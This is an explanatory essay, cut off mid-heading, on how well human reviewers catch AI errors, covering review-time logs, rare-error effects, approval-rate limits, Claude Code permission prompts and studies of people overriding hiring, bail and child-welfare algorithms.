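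Johnson randomly assigned participants to low or raised stakes. In the low-stakes version, the disease was mild and participants were promised a £1.50 bonus. In the raised-stakes version, the disease was life-threatening and participants stood to lose a £4.50 bonus if they missed a stricter accuracy target. The raised-stakes group took longer over their decisions with the AI, were no more accurate overall and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. When a participant had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the median person kept the right answer 33% of the time under raised stakes and 42% under low stakes. This last difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

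In Johnson's low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer to decide was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer against wrong advice. This estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from barely above 1 to about 7. But longer decisions were also associated with lower odds of accepting the AI's correction when the participant had been wrong. People who took longer were therefore more inclined to stick with their own view, whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for objecting than greater sensitivity to whether the advice was correct.

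The published estimates imply that, under raised stakes, extra time no longer helped people keep their correct answers, but didn't make them give up more of them either. The odds ratio of 3.09 for time, multiplied by the 0.32 adjustment for raised stakes, comes to about 1. This is a milder result than Johnson describes, which is that participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

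Only the stakes were randomly assigned, so the link with time may partly reflect which images people found confusing. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to confirm their own judgments and, under pressure, let the AI decide. They may also have had little use for extra time, since they could mostly just look at the same picture again. A patent examiner, by contrast, can use two more hours to search for documents she hasn't seen.

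Reviewers can also spend extra time on the AI's argument. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who received extremely persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, but overall accuracy didn't change. Timing started once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the extra time wasn't spent waiting for text to appear. People may have been rereading the explanation, but response times varied widely and the experiment didn't record what they did before responding.

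### Why logged review time misleads

Few organisations run experiments on their reviewers, but many have software that records when someone opens and approves each item. Treating a long interval between the two as a sign of care has problems, several of which a study of sleep recordings illustrates.

In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025) asked 16 sleep technologists to assign a sleep stage to each 30-second stretch of a recording. Some stretches came with a recommendation, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The technologists spent 2.0 seconds on a stretch without a recommendation and 2.2 seconds on one with a wrong recommendation. They were still less accurate with the wrong recommendation, at 82% compared with 85% on standard laboratory recordings and 74% compared with 81% on recordings from a kit that patients fit themselves.

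The technologists may have noticed a conflict, hesitated and then accepted the recommendation, but harder items could also explain part of the result. Holm and colleagues counted a recommendation as wrong if it differed from the technologists' majority view. They had deliberately altered one in five recommendations, yet 32% to 42% differed from the majority. Many of the "wrong" recommendations must therefore have been for stretches where competent people disagree, and such stretches would take longer and produce more errors anyway.

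The same thing can happen with invoices. A clerk might spend 20 seconds on each simple invoice and catch 90% of the errors, but spend two minutes on each complicated one and catch only half. Her log would show that she misses a larger share of errors on long checks. If her manager therefore told her to hurry, she would probably miss even more on the complicated invoices. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of review time from the difficulty of the application because supervisors assigned applications nearly at random and the office's rules, rather than the examiner, set the hours.

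Logged review times can also include time when nobody is working. Holm and colleagues measured the time for each decision as the gap since the previous one, and discarded 598 outliers that averaged 3,211 seconds, or about 54 minutes. The times they kept averaged 2.0 seconds. If they had kept the outliers, the average across roughly 9,000 decisions would have been about three and a half minutes. A median would be much less sensitive to such gaps, but it would still count a minute on the phone as review time.

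Skilled reviewers can be both faster and more accurate, as the trained airport screeners were. A manager who ranked staff by minutes per item, with the slowest first, could therefore put the best reviewer last. Staff who knew about the ranking could move up by leaving each screen open longer.

Reviewers who are actually working may still spend their time on the wrong part of an item. With the cracked coffee machine, a clerk could spend five minutes making the reply to the customer sound warmer and never open the payment record. The log would show five minutes of review, and the shop would still pay $60 too much. Recording which documents she opened would show that she skipped the payment record, but not whether she understood the documents she did open.

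### The minimum-time test

Time data are more useful for showing what a reviewer can't have done. If a decision depends on reading certain material and the approval came too quickly for anyone to have read it, the reviewer didn't carry out the check. This is one way to detect rubber-stamping, or approving without an examination that could have changed the decision.

An insurance claim might require a reviewer to read a three-page medical report with 400 words on each page. At 400 words a minute, which is fast for technical material, she would need three minutes to read it, plus time to compare it with the policy and decide on the claim. If she approved the recommendation after 20 seconds, she could have read only about 133 words, a third of the first page. At the same speed, the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim at the American health insurer Cigna leaves time to read eight words.

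It is better to overestimate reading speed than to underestimate it, because the aim is to identify approvals given too quickly for the reviewer to have read the material at any reasonable speed. Even at 1,000 words a minute, which is skimming, the report would take 72 seconds.

The calculation should include only what the reviewer has to read. The Los Angeles court attorneys who spend about four minutes on a 55-page file can't be reading every word. They are looking for particular dates, names and amounts, so a fair minimum would cover the pages where those facts appear. The method also doesn't suit every kind of material. The sleep technologists spent two seconds per decision and still agreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, because trained people can recognize a familiar pattern almost at once.

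For tasks like these, an organisation has to work out the minimum time from the task itself. Rosbach and colleagues set their countdown this way. They used a standard method that adds up the time for hand movements and mental preparation, and got about seven seconds for entering one estimate. People who tried it said seven seconds was too short, so the researchers used ten, the average time of the fastest person in the trial. An employer could similarly time its fastest competent reviewers on items with known answers.

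One fast approval may be a slip, or the item may be a duplicate that the reviewer has already read. Swaroop and colleagues removed participants for answering too quickly only if they spent less than three seconds on at least three puzzles. It is sensible to require several impossibly fast approvals before accusing anyone of not doing their job.

A reviewer might open a batch of ten claims, read them for half an hour and then approve them all within 20 seconds. If the software records only the gaps between approvals, she seems to have spent two seconds on each claim. The test should therefore use the length of the whole session. With a three-minute minimum per claim, ten claims need 30 minutes of reading, so if she was logged in for only five minutes, she can't have read most of the material.

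The test can't show that a slower review was adequate, because a clerk who opens the medical report, goes to lunch and approves the claim an hour later would easily pass.

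## Long queues and rare errors

A clerk who checks the first invoice of the day carefully may check the four-hundredth less carefully, even if she has the same amount of time for it. At least three separate processes could cause this.

Reviewers may miss errors because of habituation, in which a response weakens as the same stimulus keeps returning without consequence. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" on 200 identical prompts may click on the next one before reading it. The low-prevalence effect may also contribute, since people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer may also put less effort into checking an item because the AI's answer appears certain.

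Habituation, the low-prevalence effect and the AI's displayed confidence all lead to quick approvals and few overrides, so researchers can't use a log to tell which one is responsible. Habituation depends on how many prompts a reviewer has already answered. If it is the cause, she should do worse late in the queue even when errors are equally common throughout. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often errors occur, so an experimenter could test for it by giving two groups equally long queues with different error rates. The effect of confidence varies from item to item. Showing some reviewers the AI's confidence and others the same item without it would test for this effect.

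Habituation is the hardest to isolate, because tiredness and boredom also build up over time. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, catch fewer bad commands as a session goes on, and any of the three could explain this. Changing the look of the approval prompt without giving users a rest should reduce habituation but not tiredness.

### Rare targets in pictures

The low-prevalence effect has much better evidence, mostly from experiments in which people search pictures. In the original experiments, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep correctly answering "absent" give up each search sooner.

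Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and other objects. Half the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
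|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools before they used the key, but they noticed well over half of those mistakes a moment later. This part of the effect looks more like habituation than a failure to see. But each group had only ten people, who took less than three seconds per picture on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same thing happens to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

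In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases screened there then had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening. Rapid key-pressing can't easily explain the difference, although the proportion of cancers isn't the only thing that differs between a laboratory session and a working day.

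Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that researchers consistently attribute the effect to a higher threshold for objecting, not to lower sensitivity. The mammogram results only partly fit this explanation. Calculated with the formulas given earlier, the radiologists' threshold rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, but their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. Raising the threshold is often sensible, because an odd-looking invoice is more likely to be fine when errors are rare, but it does harm when a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

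Attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched pictures for a T among Ls, and after a quarter of the pictures they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, the rarity of the targets usually added little to the explanation of who missed them. The researchers conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rarity probably has some direct effect too. People who realised they had just missed a T might also have been more likely to say that their minds had wandered.

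The effect doesn't appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying blood cells, rarity made people more reluctant to object only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. Clerks seldom learn about the errors they miss, which might protect them a little. But participants in the studies by Fleck and Mitroff and by Dewis and colleagues missed more of the rare targets even though they got no such feedback.

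### Rarer errors from a better AI

If the pattern carries over from pictures to invoices, an improving AI makes its reviewers worse. Applying the miss rates of Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key to 1,000 invoices gives:

| Error rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Invoices reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 19 | 12 |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 72 |

The AI makes a fifth as many errors, but the clerk still misses a third as many. Here her catch rate could fall even if she meant to check just as carefully, whereas in the search model it fell because she sensibly chose to stop sooner.

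The rarity of each type of error may matter more. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an invoice queue might have a 5% error rate overall but contain a missing procurement review only once in 1,000 invoices. A clerk who is good at finding wrong totals could still overlook the missing review.

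Adding reviewers may not reduce misses when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgments of each image, which reduced most kinds of error but not misses when only 10% of images contained a target. Individuals missed more than half of those targets, so the majority was usually wrong about them. For example, if three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 65%. Stopping an item whenever any reviewer objects would cut that to 22% but cause more false alarms.

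*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including working in pairs and making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Seeded errors rely on a similar idea, keeping reviewers alert by making errors less rare. For mistaken clicks, a simpler measure based on Fleck and Mitroff's correction key could be to hold each payment for a minute so that the clerk can undo her last click.

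### Less effort when the AI looks confident

Two of the economists behind the study of radiologists also measured how an AI's confidence affects effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, updated August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and could search the web. Each statement appeared with a probability that it was true, based on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. The differences in confidence between statements came from the model's output, not from the researchers.

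Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. Some of that could be because confident cases are easier. A second experiment, with 2,000 people, helps separate that from the effect of seeing the probability, because each person judged some randomly drawn statements with the AI's probability and others without it. Showing a probability above 75% cut the average time by 7.0 seconds, and showing one below 25% cut it by 4.4 seconds. Showing one in between cut it by 1.0 second, which could be chance. People who saw every probability took about 45 seconds per statement.

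Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort clearly reduced the accuracy of participants' own information only when the AI was confident that a statement was false, and then by about 3 percentage points. Participants also got faster during the session with little change in accuracy, so a reviewer who speeds up isn't necessarily becoming habituated. Effort can matter more in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people made better decisions with a less precise one.

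To decide who should handle which statements, Agarwal and colleagues compared two accuracies at each probability. If the AI gives a 24% chance that a statement is true, software that always picks the likelier answer will call it false and be right 76% of the time. The alternative is to show a person the 24% and let her decide. The first experiment gave these estimates:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Software alone is right | A person shown the probability is right |
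|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the software when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They were equally accurate when the software's probability was about 33% or 69%. Under the resulting rule, the software decides cases below 33% and above 69%, and people decide those in between with its probability on the screen.

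In the second experiment, this rule gave 74.9% correct answers. People who judged every statement with the AI's probability got 72.3% right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. When people judged the uncertain statements without seeing the probability, the rule still gave 74.7%, so almost all the benefit came from dividing up the work. The researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model. The rule would send people 13.9% of the statements instead of 45.5%, and would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points.

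This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Near the rule's limits, the software decides alone with almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which few companies would accept for large payments. The rule also lets the AI's confident mistakes through. If the agent that handled the $45,000 invoice was confident, nobody would have seen the invoice under this rule.

### More items than minutes

Even reviewers who never lose concentration can run out of time. With *N* items a day, *L* minutes needed for each and *C* minutes available, full review is possible only if

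*C* ≥ *N* × *L*

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses this condition to analyse fields such as patent examination, where AI lets people submit far more material than examiners can read. Dividing *C* by *N* × *L* gives the coverage ratio, the share of the necessary review time that the organisation has.

Suppose two clerks each have five hours a day to check invoices, or 600 minutes in total, and each invoice takes nine minutes. Fifty invoices take 450 minutes, so the clerks can check them all, up to a limit of 66 a day. If the company starts using AI more widely and the volume rises to 500, checking every invoice would take 4,500 minutes a day, which requires 15 clerks. The two clerks could check about 13% of the invoices.

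The two clerks must decide how to spend their 600 minutes on the 500 invoices. This example assumes that 5% of the invoices are wrong, the search curve applies with a κ of 5 minutes, and a clerk needs one minute to open and read an invoice before she can find an error.

| Plan | Minutes per invoice | Errors caught, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 500 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Check 150 at random | 4 | 3.4 |
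| Check 67 at random | 9 | 2.7 |

Checking all 500 invoices catches the fewest errors of the three plans, but it is the only one that lets the company say a person approved every invoice. Its low ranking depends on the minute spent opening the evidence for each invoice. If the evidence were already on the screen, a 1.2-minute look at every invoice would catch 5.3 errors, more than either of the other plans. In every case, about 20 or more errors go undetected each day.

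Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the workload keeps growing by a similar percentage each year. Naito calculates that at 30% annual growth, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. These figures come from a theoretical model, and real surges can be more abrupt. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI drafting.

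Naito therefore proposes a cap on the work that reviewers accept. The cap would be based on things software can count, such as pages and patent claims, so that nobody spends review time deciding what to admit. The drawback is that work is delayed. If 500 invoices still arrive each day and the clerks review 66, the backlog grows by 434 a day. A cap makes more sense when it discourages submissions, or when the organisation runs the AI itself and can have it produce fewer recommendations.

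### When people see only flagged cases

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases saves time and makes errors more common in their queue, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But reviewers cannot catch an error that the selection method misses.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, estimated this loss for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if its overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of the total. In a simulation based on government audit records, 27 jurisdictions (states or the District of Columbia) started at or above that level. Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of choosing what staff check before benefits go out:

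| What reviewers check | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Only the discrepancies that an AI flags | 19 |
| Whole parts of a case, starting with the cases a statistical model rates riskiest | 25 |
| AI flags first, then ordinary review of cases without flags | 26 |

The simulated AI compares the documents in a file with what the caseworker entered. It flags 80% of the errors that the file could reveal, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so together they fix 64% of these visible errors. But if an applicant never mentioned a job, the file probably contains nothing to flag. Even when the simulated AI flagged every visible error, checking flags alone brought only 21 jurisdictions below 6%. The number also depends heavily on which errors count as visible, and ranges from 14 under a narrow definition to 27 under a very broad one.

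Flags still help because they show reviewers where to look. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Reviewing by risk alone typically took about seven times as long as combining flags with ordinary review in the jurisdictions where both methods reached the target.

A flag can also draw attention away from the rest of a case. In the combined method, reviewers check only the flagged discrepancy. The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target partly for this reason. When reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, though usually at a higher cost.

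Nobody has yet tested this system on real case files. The simulation's success rates are assumptions, and they stay the same however rare errors become. Cases without flags should contain fewer errors, so tired or inattentive reviewers might catch a smaller share of those errors than the simulation assumes.

An organisation that can't review all its unflagged cases can check a random sample of them. Suppose the two clerks check 20 of 400 unflagged invoices a day. They will catch at most about 5% of the errors in that group, so sampling will leave most errors uncorrected. But after 20 working days they will have checked 400 invoices, and if 1% are wrong, about four of those will contain errors that the flags missed. If the clerks notice that one of these errors is a missing procurement review, the company will know that its flags need a rule for large invoices.

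### Rotation and larger decisions

Rotating reviewers between tasks may help with tiredness and mind-wandering, but it adds no review time, and errors are just as rare for the next reviewer. Fleck and Mitroff prompted their participants to take a break after every 200 pictures, and those without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. This is only indirect evidence, because a short break isn't the same as a change of task.

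Another option is to ask reviewers for fewer but larger decisions. Instead of approving 500 commands at half a minute each, a reviewer could approve 50 plans of ten commands at five minutes each. Both take 250 minutes, so this doesn't save time, but the reviewer sees a tenth as many prompts and has less opportunity to become habituated. Each decision is also more likely to involve an error. If 1% of commands are wrong, independently of one another, almost 10% of the plans contain at least one wrong command.

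It is unclear whether grouping commands into one decision would help reviewers catch more errors, because they would still have to find one bad command among ten. An agent may also depart from a plan after a reviewer approves it. Grouping probably works best when the steps make sense only together, as when one command copies a database and the next deletes the original.

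## What an approval rate says about error catching

A reviewer's approval rate is easy to collect, whether she approves 500 commands or 50 plans, but it isn't enough to grade the review step because careful review and no review can produce the same rate. Combined with the AI's error rate, however, it sets an upper limit on the share of errors she can have caught.

### The formula and its one firm limit

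The approval rate follows from the error rate (*q*), the catch rate (*d*) and the false alarm rate (*f*). Correct recommendations make up 1 − *q* of the queue, and the reviewer approves 1 − *f* of them. Wrong ones make up *q*, and she approves 1 − *d* of them. Adding the two gives the approval rate:

*A* = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *d*)

Suppose three clerks each review 1,000 invoices, of which 50 are wrong, and each approves 97%. Nora is careful and rejects an invoice only when she has found an error. Luis rejects invoices that look unusual, most of which are fine. Omar rejects 3% at random without reading any.

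| | Errors caught | Correct invoices overridden | Errors escaped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 30 | 0 | 20 | 97% |
| Luis | 5 | 25 | 45 | 97% |
| Omar (on average) | 1.5 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 97% |

An invoice clerk who overrode 30 correct AI recommendations and no wrong ones would also have an approval rate of 97%. The approval rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the reviewer caught any errors, except in the unusual case where the AI is wrong more often than the reviewer approves.

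It does set a maximum, because a reviewer can't catch more errors than she makes overrides. The share of items she overrides is

1 − *A* = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*

The last term can't be negative, so *qd* can't be larger than 1 − *A*. Dividing by *q* gives

*d* ≤ (1 − *A*)/*q*

For the three clerks, the limit is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. Nora reaches it because she has no false alarms. If only 1% of the invoices had been wrong, a 97% approval rate would have set no limit, because 30 overrides would have been enough to catch all ten errors.

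| Approval rate | Highest possible catch rate if 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 97% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 99% | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 99.5% | 50% | 10% | 5% |

A manager who sees 99% approval and knows that about 5% of recommendations are wrong can conclude that clerks approved at least 40 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 items. She can work this out without knowing how the clerks work, but she needs a decent estimate of the error rate for the same queue. At 97% approval, for example, clerks could catch at most 75% of the errors if the error rate is 4%, and at most 50% if it is 6%.

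A low approval rate is even weaker evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors. A clerk who softens the wording of 200 draft replies out of 1,000 has an approval rate of at most 80%. She could have made all those changes without noticing a single factual error, though the rate may make her look thorough.

When errors are uncommon, the approval rate depends mostly on how reviewers handle correct recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate lowers the approval rate as much as a 19-point rise in the catch rate. A small increase in how often clerks query correct invoices could therefore hide a collapse in error catching from a manager watching the approval rate.

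Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose 5% of an AI's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors and raise no false alarms, so they approve 96% of items. If the AI improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the approval rate rises to 99.2%. It rises by the same amount if the AI stays the same and the reviewers' catch rate falls to 16%. Reviewers miss 2 errors per 1,000 items in the first case and 42 in the second.

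### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it takes actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

Many users may well click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate can't establish this. If 3% or fewer of the prompts deserve rejection, users could be catching every one of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, users who caught every dangerous command would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who caught none and otherwise behaved the same. Nearly all of the 30 rejections per 1,000 prompts would then be for other reasons, such as a harmless command that wasn't what the user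 wanted.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts. Rejections have since fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. The agent may be proposing better commands, or users may have become less careful, and the two percentages fit either explanation.

Users rejected 39% of plans, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. Anthropic suggests that they scrutinise plans more than single commands. However, plans may also be wrong more often, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how many bad plans users approved.

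To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

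Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The automated check Anthropic compared them with blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation might explain the decline.

These numbers are much more informative than the 97%, because the researchers knew which prompt was wrong. With more than 1,000 people, the average is also fairly precise, with sampling error putting it between about 12% and 16%. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so we can't distinguish a generally careful tester from a lucky one. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't tell whether those who approved the command failed to see the danger or saw something odd and let it pass.

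The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to stop a command that deletes files and knew less about which commands were normal. Real users might therefore do better. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command, so real users might also do worse.

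The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the average. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who met the dangerous command late may have been less careful to begin with. This would matter less if Anthropic chose the command's position at random for each tester before the session began, but it doesn't describe how it chose it.

Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most of these prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss 59% of them.

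The same announcement advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers depend on. The earlier post also says that the automated check is not a direct substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the study, which measured how people respond to a long series of prompts, not how well a careful engineer examines one important change.

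### Hiring managers who overrule a test

If reviewers let most of the dangerous commands through, an employer might ask them to override more often, but the extra overrides help only if enough of them are right. If an escaped error does ten times as much harm as wrongly overriding a correct recommendation, at least one override in 11 must be right. Luis, whose overrides were right five times out of 30, would pass that test, ignoring the time he spends. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, more than half of the overrides must be right.

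Several studies have measured whether people's overrides improve results at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced.

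The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one in the same pool, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions their applicant pools allowed. The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed, because half left within about 99 days and all the firms paid for weeks of training.

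Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%, but managers who made more exceptions lost some of that benefit. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), the people they hired had 6% to 7% shorter tenures, a difference of about a week for a typical employee.

Managers who make many exceptions might have weaker green applicants to choose from. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers had chosen a red applicant first, the passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the red, and the passed-over yellows 12% longer. Managers might also have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign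 of this in the output data, which covered about a quarter of employees.

The evidence that these managers overrode the test too often is fairly strong, though not experimental. The researchers couldn't see who was offered a job, so if every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely. They also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs or where people work in teams.

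### Judges who override a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the override rate did not indicate whether people were overriding well. The study of hiring managers, by contrast, might suggest that a high override rate is a bad sign.

One study examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

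Comparing raw results would be unfair, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. The researchers instead asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

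They estimate that overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm while the other 10% did better. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who didn't, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups didn't clearly differ in years of experience or political affiliation, although former police officers were less likely to be in the group that beat the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the difference wasn't just luck.

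The judges' results seem to have depended on how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

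These results depend on the estimated outcomes for detained defendants and on the assumption that judges care only about misconduct, which is all the law allows them to consider. The main findings barely changed when the researchers tried several other ways of estimating those outcomes and several definitions of misconduct.

A randomised trial gives a more favourable view of judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. For a random half of the cases, the judge received an algorithm's recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without payment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge didn't see it and about 24% when the judge did, so the recommendation had a small influence.

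Seeing the recommendation didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions. But following the algorithm every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, because it would have imposed bail more often on people who would not have offended or missed court. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign, in a separate analysis of the overrides, that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

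The two studies measured different things, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so they measured only which was better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, and these tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions. A reviewer can improve on a system that is too harsh without being any better at telling good cases from bad.

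Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that risk tools have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing. They found frequent overrides but limited evidence on when overrides help, and no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. Frequent overrides show that judges don't always follow the tools, but a judge could still override good recommendations and follow bad ones, as Luis mostly does with invoices.

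### Screeners who received wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The county later found that the system had been miscalculating some of the inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen, using 11,802 referrals in which the workers had a real choice.

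The system labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to drop one needed a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of the cases with this label for investigation, and 57% of the cases that had been given the label by mistake.

The pattern was clearer when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers therefore seem to have identified families who needed help, not just cases that the corrected algorithm would have rated higher.

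De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers did well because they could still open the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Both explanations are plausible, but a study of past decisions can't confirm them. Staff who start work with the score on the screen may never develop the same skill. The workers also didn't catch every error, and they still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label. Some of those cases may have deserved investigation anyway, since a family with a lower score isn't necessarily safe.

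The hotline also shows that an overall rate can stay the same while decisions change. Workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county could carry out only so many investigations. But they chose different calls, and the share they investigated among cases that the corrected tool rated as mandatory rose from 58% to 71%.

### Blocking overrides in a shop

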